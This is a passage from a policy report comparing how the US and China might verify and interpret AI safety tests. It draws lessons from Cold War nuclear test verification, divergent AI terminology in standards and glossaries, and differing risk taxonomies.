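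This did not prove that every Soviet test had been legal. Even with a large correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that several of the largest tests after 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, though they thought an even larger correction or local rock properties might explain the excess. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) used better data and found five tests with estimates between 157 and 170 kilotons. These were also consistent with compliance, but Sykes could not exclude an excess of 10% or less. Seismologists could confidently identify a test above about 190 kilotons, so they could rule out gross cheating but not a slight excess.

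The treaty's original protocol would have helped each country calibrate its formula, because it required the other to provide the yields and other details of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area. But this exchange was due only on ratification, which the United States delayed while complaining that it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

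### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to replace remote seismic measurement with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so analysts can estimate the yield from the speed and the properties of the rock.

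The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods could match this if the two sides calibrated the Soviet site. Even without calibration, analysts could reduce the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If three independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. But averaging could not remove the error caused by hot rock under Nevada, because that error shifted the P-wave estimates in the same direction every time.

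CORRTEX also depended on judgement. When analysts applied it to an American explosion of 62 kilotons in granite, one time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. They needed results from earlier tests in similar rock to know which window to use. A one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could also change the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

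In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Under the terms of this Joint Verification Experiment, both explosions had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, and the visitors could use seismic instruments and a CORRTEX-type method. The governments kept the official results secret, but newspapers reported some of the figures.

| Explosion | Reported measurement (kilotons) |
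|---|---|
| American test in Nevada | 155 and 163 by American CORRTEX cables in two holes; 140 by Soviet seismic stations |
| Soviet test at Semipalatinsk | 115 by the American team on site; 122 by the Soviet team on site |

At Semipalatinsk, the two teams' measurements differed by only about 6%. The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans, because their preferred method, CORRTEX, put their own test above the treaty limit, while the seismic method they had dismissed put it below. The State Department declared that the explosion had complied with the treaty. It may well have complied, since the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error, but the department was now allowing for error in a way that Washington had refused to do for Moscow.

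The Soviet explosion also gave seismologists an independent check on their formulas. The two on-site readings average about 119 kilotons, which the published Semipalatinsk formula converts to a magnitude of 6.05. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 from that magnitude, the correction adopted in 1977, and then used the Nevada formula would estimate about 200 kilotons. A test that both teams had measured well below the limit could thus have looked like a clear violation. American seismologists had worked out the formulas for both sites before the experiment, and the National Academies count their confirmation among the triumphs of American monitoring research.

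One explosion could not calibrate every part of the Semipalatinsk test site. Sykes divided its main testing area into three zones and found that magnitudes in one zone needed an adjustment of 0.145 compared with another, enough to change an estimated yield by about 50%.

### Better measurement or better relations?

Negotiators completed new verification protocols in 1990, which allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate consented to ratification unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to the Arms Control Association. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the joint experiment's success for the ratification. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the experiment as a case where intense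 rivals worked together on verification and made arms control easier.

The sequence of events only partly supports this. Researchers had demonstrated the difference between the sites by the early 1970s, and the US government had accepted it in principle by 1977. If better science had been enough, the United States could have corrected its estimates and ratified the treaty a decade earlier. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations used the uncertainty to postpone pressure for a complete test ban, which they opposed. CORRTEX suited this purpose because technicians must install it before an explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests under a complete ban. In 1988, a senior Pentagon official who had just left office wrote that some colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage.

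Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral observers. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site and had sued the US government for data from the experiment. But their account of the technical dispute agrees with that of the Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress as a whole. They also describe White House actions that are hard to explain by a desire for better data. In 1987, members of Congress proposed installing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

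Soviet policy also changed for political reasons. A foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had accepted the American approach to avoid offending the Reagan and Bush administrations, because it wanted agreements on strategic weapons and conventional forces in Europe. Without this change, American technicians would probably not have been at a Soviet test shaft in 1988.

Measurement still made a difference. Some senators had objected that nobody could measure Soviet tests with enough confidence, and friendlier relations could not settle whether a past explosion had yielded 140 or 200 kilotons. The protocols addressed that objection with a procedure that both militaries had tried. Political change probably explains the timing of ratification, while agreed measurement helps to explain why the vote was unanimous. This gives some support to Keohane's claim that standards help states to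 judge each other's conduct, though the standard was of little use for 14 years without an agreed way to apply it. Limiting large tests also mattered less by 1990, because more accurate missiles and better methods of predicting yields had made such tests less important.

### Counting soldiers and warheads

Rivals can fail to agree on a count even of something as familiar as soldiers. In 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in central Europe. Both alliances came to accept the idea of a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each. In 1976, the Warsaw Pact declared that it had about 805,000 in the area, while NATO estimated about 960,000. To reach that ceiling, the Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own figures and about 260,000 by NATO's.

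The disagreement was partly about whom to count. Some Eastern soldiers worked in construction or did other jobs that civilians did in the West, and the two alliances had no common rule for including them. The Warsaw Pact never supplied enough detail for NATO to find the source of the gap. It's also possible that neither side wanted an agreement enough to resolve the matter. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty. The following year, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe instead limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and defined each in detail. Inspectors can count tanks more easily than they can establish who is a soldier, but the Pact was also collapsing by then.

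The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, avoided such a dispute by using counting rules. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The treaty therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check a sample of missiles to confirm that none carried more. A heavy bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The first 150 American bombers equipped with those missiles counted as ten warheads each, although some could carry twenty.

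The treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads was therefore not an accurate count of real ones. Both governments knew this and accepted it, because either could apply the rules to the other's bombers and missiles and get the same total. For judging compliance, a crude rule that gives everyone the same answer can be better than a more realistic estimate that the parties cannot agree on. The rules also affected behaviour, because bombs on aircraft used up less of the limit than warheads on missiles.

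### A joint dictionary

Nuclear powers have also tried agreeing on terminology alone. In 2015, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France published a joint glossary that defined 227 nuclear terms in the languages of all five countries. It gave diplomats and translators common reference points. China led the group that produced it, which was notable because China had stayed outside most of the earlier American-Soviet bargaining.

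Critics thought the glossary was a meagre result for several years of work. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted the five to reduce their arsenals, and it did nothing towards that. Others complained that it borrowed many definitions from existing documents and mostly avoided the concepts over which the five disagreed. It contained no limits or tests, so it could not have settled a dispute like the one over Soviet explosions, in which both sides already knew what "150 kilotons" meant.

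### What AI has in common with a nuclear test

A nuclear explosion has a single yield however it is measured, so when CORRTEX and seismology disagree, a better method can get closer to the true figure. Chemists can determine the yield to within about 10% by analysing the debris. An AI model's ability to help with a weapon leaves no comparable physical evidence, so testers may have no independent measurement against which to check their scores.

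The closest physical quantity in AI is the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is already presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold resembles a START counting rule. It is easy to state, but models trained with the same amount of computing can have very different abilities, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

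On-site calibration has a more promising counterpart in AI evaluation, since American and Chinese testers could each run their own tests on the same models and compare the results. With open-weight models, they could do this without visiting each other. They could be much less certain that a conversion between their scores would also hold for the next model, as the mistaken estimate of 300 kilotons for Longshot suggests. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and verification methods suitable subjects for joint research by rivals, but they warn that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers can expose sensitive information. Nuclear negotiators had a similar concern about analysing a bomb's debris, which might have required details of the design, whereas they could estimate the yield from seismic waves without learning how the bomb worked.

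Governments can set a clear limit for AI, such as a pass mark, but they would also need rules for results close to it. The test ban's negotiators agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, and analysts could look for a pattern in about 500 American and Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1990. Each country releases far fewer leading AI models, and their designs change quickly, so testers would have much less evidence for telling a real breach from an unlucky score.

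The United States could also estimate the size of large Soviet tests without any protocol, because seismic waves from Kazakhstan reached stations in Norway and elsewhere whether or not Moscow approved. An AI model that a company or an army keeps for its own use produces no such signal for foreign testers to measure.

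## Do rival states mean the same thing by the same AI terms?

The Cold War rivals agreed on what a kiloton was, but American and Chinese officials have less common ground on the meaning of AI terms, starting with "safety".

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so "AI safety" and "AI security" become the same phrase in Chinese. Zhao (2026) explains the difference in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "Not all *anquan* is the same"), a proposal to Chinese engineers. Safety concerns harm that a system might do to the people and things around it, usually by accident, while security concerns harm that attackers might do to the system. For example, a self-driving car is unsafe if it fails to recognise pedestrians and insecure if it accepts software from a hacker.

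Zhao wants separate words because the two problems interact. A developer may argue that its car has a safeguard against every hazard its engineers have identified, but a hacker could still install a false update that changes how the car perceives objects. If the documents call both problems *anquan*, reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask how the car verifies its updates.

Similarly, if China announced that a model had passed an *anquan* test, a foreign government would be unsure whether the testers had asked the model for dangerous advice, tried to steal its parameters, or done both.

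In English versions of official Chinese documents, the choice between "safety" and "security" depends largely on the translator. The English version of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has "safety" in its title, but its first principle endorses "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places. DigiChina's 2019 translation, *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*, uses "security" throughout, even in a passage about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Those laws forbid robots to harm people, which English-speaking researchers would normally call a matter of safety.

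*Anquan* can also refer to political control of what a model writes. The word appears twice in the title of a Chinese national standard for chatbots and similar services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated it once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". CSET explains in its introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* that the draft dealt mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of its monopoly on power. The final version, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has much more detail on topics such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. Foreign officials told that a model meets this standard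 would probably learn more about its censorship and data handling than about its ability to help with a weapon.

"Safety" and "security" can have the same Chinese translation. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security and crime. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The two names are identical when translated literally into Chinese, so a reader in Beijing might not notice the change.

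In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It presented the change as a turn away from regulation, but still asked CAISI to look at risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The work therefore changed less than the new name suggests.

China launched a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in the same month that Britain renamed its institute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China has begun to discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI more concretely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, went further and wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

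China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Clark and urges caution about "imagined convergence". Its main example is an AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and released in both Chinese and English. It also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks the vague Chinese term has started to include international worries about AI, such as threats to human survival. Both observations can be true, since a broad word can gain new meanings and keep its old ones. To tell whether they share a concern, negotiators would need to name the specific danger they mean, such as AI helping someone make a virus.

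Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保) for security and keeping *anquan* for safety. The proposal applies to papers, textbooks and engineering documents but would not change the names of existing laws and standards, so official Chinese texts will remain ambiguous for now. Zhao also recommends putting the English word in brackets at first use, which diplomats could do immediately.

### Which systems would an agreement cover?

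If two governments promise to test certain AI systems, their definitions determine which systems they must test. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), the main international vocabulary, defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. China's national terminology standard of the same year, GB/T 41867-2022, has almost the same definition.

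The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act follows it closely. Under both, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The word "infers" excludes some simple software. For example, a program that applies fixed tax rules could count as AI under a literal reading of the ISO/IEC definition, because it produces decisions for a human purpose. But the Act's introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

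The OECD and the EU also refer to "explicit or implicit objectives", while ISO/IEC refer to objectives defined by humans. A lawyer could argue that the ISO/IEC definition excludes a system pursuing a goal it picked up during training, which might be the kind of system that most worries the negotiators. This argument would probably fail, because developers give every commercial model some purpose. All these definitions cover the large language models that the US and China are most concerned about.

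The terms for especially capable models cause more confusion. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) gives a draft definition of a related term, "foundation model": a model that people can use or readily adapt for a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". A model that designs proteins could therefore be a foundation model, because biologists can adapt it to many tasks. It would probably be too specialised to count as general-purpose in the EU, even though it might help someone design a toxin.

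"Frontier AI" has the least stable meaning. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed at Britain's 2023 summit, used the term mainly for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. By this definition, an unchanged model can stop being frontier AI because its competitors have improved. California's law on frontier AI instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

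The same system can therefore fall inside one category and outside another that sounds similar.

| Example | Covered by | Not covered by |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies fixed tax rules | "AI system" in ISO/IEC 22989, read literally | "AI system" in the EU's AI Act |
| Language model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Presumption of "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act | "Frontier model" in California's law |
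| Model that designs proteins | "Foundation model" in the draft ISO/IEC amendment | Probably "general-purpose AI model" in the EU's AI Act |
| Chatbot that does many different tasks passably | "General AI" in ISO/IEC 22989 | "General AI" in the sense of doing everything a human can |

The last row covers "artificial general intelligence", a term that often causes confusion. ISO/IEC 22989 treats it as a synonym for "general AI" and requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, which today's leading chatbots easily achieve. A note in the standard acknowledges that many people use the term for systems that can do every task a human can. A promise not to build "artificial general intelligence" would already be broken under the main definition, but might not be under the one in the note.

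### How an international AI standard is made

SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology (JTC 1), wrote the ISO/IEC vocabulary. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and has its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that represents the United States in ISO. ANSI also runs the secretariat of JTC 1, which has 35 participating national bodies and 65 observers, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*. China takes part through its Standardization Administration, a government agency.

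A standard usually starts with a proposal from a national body. If enough members support it, experts from interested countries write a draft in a working group, and the committee comments on it. The national bodies then vote, with one vote per country. Under ISO and IEC directives, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

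If 32 participating countries vote and no observers do, a draft with 22 votes in favour and 10 against would have its two-thirds majority but would still fail, because 10 is more than a quarter of 32. Blocking the draft takes nine votes, so the United States and China could not do it by themselves even if they voted together. Neither has the veto it would have in bilateral talks.

The committees also aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on matters of substance. This does not require unanimity, though unanimity seems common. The resolutions in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) passed unanimously unless the text noted otherwise. Many of these resolutions concern routine business, such as setting up a joint working group, so they are weak evidence of agreement on anything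 controversial.

Nobody has to follow the finished standard unless a law or contract requires it. Committees expect this to happen, and the draft amendment reminds members that governments may refer to such standards in national regulations.

Officials in the United States and China have both found the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989 good enough to use in their own documents. This is better evidence of their support than the standard's publication, which does not prove that either country voted for it. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the standard and partly from the OECD's wording. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that a Chinese white paper on AI standards adopted the standard's description of an AI system's life cycle, which runs from the first idea through testing and use to retirement.

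SC 42 is also working on testing standards, which would bring the two countries closer to a common procedure. The table shows the latest known stage of each project.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI terms | Published July 2022 |
| 22989, Amendment 1 | Terms for generative AI | Vote on draft closed November 2025; unpublished in April 2026 |
| 22989, Amendment 2 | Further changes to AI terms | Project registered October 2025 |
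| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| TR 42106 | Benchmarking the quality of AI systems | Published July 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project in August 2026 |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing systems that generate text | Working draft in June 2026 |

SC 42's finished documents are fairly general. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI, choosing tests based on each system's risks. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026) is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements.

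Two unfinished projects are closer to the tests that rival governments would want to compare. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7* concerns red teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave. It would define terms and cover how to choose objectives and plan the exercises. The project began in April 2025, and in August 2026 *Testing of AI*, from Germany's national standards body, DIN, still listed it as an approved work item. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* would also cover red teaming, as well as how to analyze, interpret and document results. This standard could fill a gap, because the Network's guidance on automated tests doesn't cover interpretation.

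Singapore proposed that standard. The United States and China both take part in the committee's work despite their political rivalry. According to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, organisers expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts at the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, including delegations from both countries. The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, prepared its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) for a November 2025 meeting of JTC 1 in Chengdu, China.

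Slowness is a more obvious weakness. Members finished voting on the draft definition of "large language model" in November 2025, three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. SC 42 had registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* before that vote closed. Such delays are tolerable for basic terms, but a detailed protocol for testing the newest models could be out of date before it is published.

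### The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries

Military terms need a different forum, because SC 42 writes mainly for companies and civilian agencies. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

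In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, head of the American delegation, recalls that the participants soon found they could not understand each other precisely without agreed definitions. They began with six terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2024: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared the definitions their governments had already published instead of looking for a shared definition, which they thought would be a lowest common denominator.

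The American and Chinese teams produced glossaries with similar headings. The American team published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* in August 2024, drawing heavily on Pentagon documents. The Chinese glossary was written by a group of 14 that included two retired senior colonels and two researchers from the National University of Defense Technology. Neither glossary is official policy.

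In February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions included "catastrophic risk", defined as an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a nation's people or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable land unusable. For the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, so an attack that killed one million and left most infrastructure and livable land usable would not qualify.

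The most useful differences between the American and Chinese glossaries are where the two sides would use different names for the same situation. The American glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese glossary follows a 2022 government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that humans cannot predict.

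An armed drone that chooses its own targets but returns when its operator presses a button is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. It would not count as an "unacceptable" one by the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it. A ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons" that used the Chinese definition would therefore affect very few real weapons. The drone would not be autonomous at all under ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves that word for systems that can change their own goals or intended field of use without outside control.

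The Chinese and American definitions of "meaningful human control" set different conditions. The Chinese group describes the phrase as a scholarly term, not an official military one, and interprets it as human confirmation at critical points, including before a strike. The American definition requires informed decisions about the use of a weapon, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. An American officer might think a well-tested missile defence system met these conditions even if it fired automatically at incoming missiles, while a Chinese officer could object that nobody had confirmed the target.

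The American glossary defines "transparency" as the extent to which people can get information about an AI system. The Chinese definition also requires clear information about data, algorithms and decisions, but adds that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests". If both governments promised to be transparent about their AI tests, China could cite this condition when withholding a result. The United States would probably also keep military secrets, even though its experts' glossary has no such condition, so the Chinese wording may simply state a limit that both governments would apply.

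Late in 2025, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI and proposed one. Under that definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with human objectives, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. In the American glossary, a system is out of control only if humans are unable to direct or oversee it. A software agent that deletes the wrong files but stops when its user tells it to could therefore be out of control under the Chinese definition but not the American one.

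The Chinese entry also covers losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. If a terrorist learned to make a nerve agent from a chatbot that followed every instruction, the Chinese experts could call it loss of control. Most American specialists would call it misuse, because the chatbot did what its user wanted. A joint count of "loss of control" cases would be meaningless unless both sides first agreed which of these situations to include.

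Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese glossary, said the aim of the exercise was to understand why the two sides define terms differently. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought some of the most useful documents were early memos in which each side described how AI systems can fail. Each team could see that the other understood the dangers, which weakened the argument that a country should rush ahead because a careless rival would do so anyway.

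Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped to pay for the dialogue, traced the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons to the publication of the glossary. The presidents met less than three months after the glossary appeared, but the experts had reached a common understanding on this principle before publication, and nothing in the record shows that either president needed a definition to accept it. The glossaries contain no entry for "evaluation" or "benchmark", so they would not help much in comparing test results.

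### A common list between allies

The United States and the European Union tried to write joint definitions of AI terms. Their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating economic policy, published a first list of 65 terms in May 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. The two sides could draw on much shared material, including OECD documents and ISO/IEC standards, and defining a word like "bias" did not require either side to reveal military secrets.

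The list was not binding, and it did not bring the two sides' policies together. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Trump administration has since attacked European regulation of American technology companies. American and European officials can now understand each other's terms quite well and still disagree about what the law should require. If allies still disagree, a Chinese-American dictionary is unlikely to settle a dispute about policy.

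### Who gains from a chosen standard?

A single technical standard may benefit everybody, but companies whose products already meet it gain most. The same applies to the choice between an American and a Chinese test protocol. People who write standards often present them as neutral solutions to technical problems, a view that the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe tested in *Setting International Standards* (2003) by comparing American and European influence in ISO and IEC.

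Mattli and Büthe argued that influence over international standards depends on good information and early participation, not just market size or military power. European countries typically have one national standards body, closely connected to industry, which hears of new proposals early and presents a single position on behalf of its companies. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often learned of international proposals too late to shape them. Mattli and Büthe studied ordinary products rather than AI, and the Americans now hold the secretariat of SC 42. But China's system is centrally organised, which is the feature of the European model they thought important.

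The definition of a frontier model can decide who has to pay for tests, while few companies gain or lose much from the definition of a neural network. Setting the limit for frontier models at 10^26 operations, for example, would spare developers who stay just below it.

Dong Ting makes a stronger argument about the vocabulary of risk in an article for Tsinghua CISS. She writes that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. She argues that Europe's emphasis on "trustworthy AI" suits its expertise in regulation, and that China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" supports its case that a few countries should not monopolise governance. These interests are plausible, but a term can serve the interests of those who use it and still describe a real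 danger. The American part of her argument is also dated, since Washington removed "safety" from the name of its institute.

Both governments openly compete over standards. When the US Commerce Department created CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". A month later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed officials to use American influence in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". China's National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party and the government issued in 2021, is milder. It called on China to "actively participate in international standardization activities" and set a target of converting more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025. A country that plans to adopt so many international standards has a strong interest in making them fit what its companies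 already do.

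## How far do national and international lists of AI risks overlap?

Two governments could define every term the same way and still test their models for different harms. One might check whether a chatbot helps people make nerve agents, and the other whether it criticises the government. To interpret a "safety test" result, people therefore need to know the risk taxonomy, or list of harms, on which the test was based.

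### What a taxonomy decides

Testers rarely write questions about a harm that is missing from their list, so the list limits what they can find. For example, if the list omits cyberattacks, a model may pass every test and still be very good at hacking.

Lists also differ in how finely they divide each harm. In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues discuss eight main risks. A taxonomy from 2024 has 314, and the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has more than 1,700, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A longer list does not necessarily cover more kinds of harm. Suppose one government lists "discrimination", while another has separate entries for discrimination by race, sex, religion, age and disability. A researcher who matches entries word for word will find no overlap, but one who groups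 the second government's entries under a single heading may find complete overlap.

### Twenty-four policies in one scheme

The taxonomy with 314 risks comes from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, which compares 24 documents. Eight came from governments: five sets of Chinese rules, two EU laws and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The other 16 were the usage policies of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Baidu in China.

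The researchers read every line themselves because language models might have invented risks. They noted each risk named in the documents and merged different wordings of the same one. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed, while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers put both rules under "advice in heavily regulated industries". They then sorted the 314 risks into 45 categories, the 45 into 16, and the 16 into four broad groups: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

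They compared governments at the level of the 45 categories.

| Government | Categories covered, out of 45 | A risk that the other two did not mention |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 23 | Exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation |
| United States | 20 (16 in another passage) | Making jobs worse or causing harmful disruption to the labour force |
| China | 23 | Disrupting social order, for example by subverting state authority |

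The text of *AIR 2024* says that seven categories are common to all three, but it names ten: automated decision-making, unsafe autonomous operation, professional advice, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, violations of specific rights, discrimination, other crimes, and two categories about privacy. Ten is less than half of the 23 categories in the Chinese documents. The ten do not include help with weapons or cyberattacks, although rival governments would have most reason to test for these dangers together.

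The totals depend heavily on how the researchers divided the risks. They produced 60 of the 314 by combining 20 personal characteristics, such as race and age, with three kinds of discriminatory activity. Similar combinations produced another 72 for privacy, so the two subjects account for 132 risks, or 42% of the total. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) bases a safety benchmark on the taxonomy. In a benchmark that weighted every risk equally, privacy and discrimination would make up 42% of the score.

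Policies can also share a broad category but differ in what they include in it. Every company prohibited harassment, which the researchers divided into 11 forms, such as threats, trolling and publishing someone's private details. The most detailed policies, from DeepSeek and the Canadian company Cohere, each named six of the 11 forms, so they could have as few as one in common.

A document can also mention a risk without requiring anyone to address it. Only seven of the EU's 23 categories came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, and many of the others appeared in non-binding passages that explain the law. Company policies seem to follow the law where it is stricter. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu covered more than 90% of the categories in China's rules for generative AI, and no other company's policy mentioned disrupting social order.

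*AIR 2024* covers policies as of mid-2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, so the document that represented the United States is no longer in force. The study also excluded the policies in which AI companies commit to testing for dangerous capabilities before a release, because it was meant to compare what companies forbid users to do with what governments forbid. That choice was reasonable, but it means the study reveals little about the most extreme dangers.

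### When both countries mention the same risk

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked at whether the two countries understood each risk in the same way. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and extracted 430 passages. They called the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it also contained important differences, and "weak" if most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities.

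| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

*AIR 2024* lists privacy among the concerns that China and the United States share, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that privacy was the only risk with weak overlap. Both studies used Biden's order and several of the same Chinese rules. Their results could differ because *AIR 2024* records whether a document mentions a risk, and two governments can both mention privacy while wanting to protect people from different things.

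The grades are judgements. Two of the researchers graded each risk independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed. The American evidence was also narrow, since 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order.

China and the United States both recognise the danger of chemical and biological weapons, but they can test for it very differently. CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in a safety benchmark, placing them under "content security" in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much more an AI system could help someone make a weapon than the internet already did. A test for forbidden content might fail a chatbot for explaining that mixing bleach with acid releases chlorine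 gas, but a test for added danger would probably pass it, because that fact is in school textbooks. A chatbot that refused nearly every question, but gave expert help when a user rephrased one, could pass the first test and fail the second.

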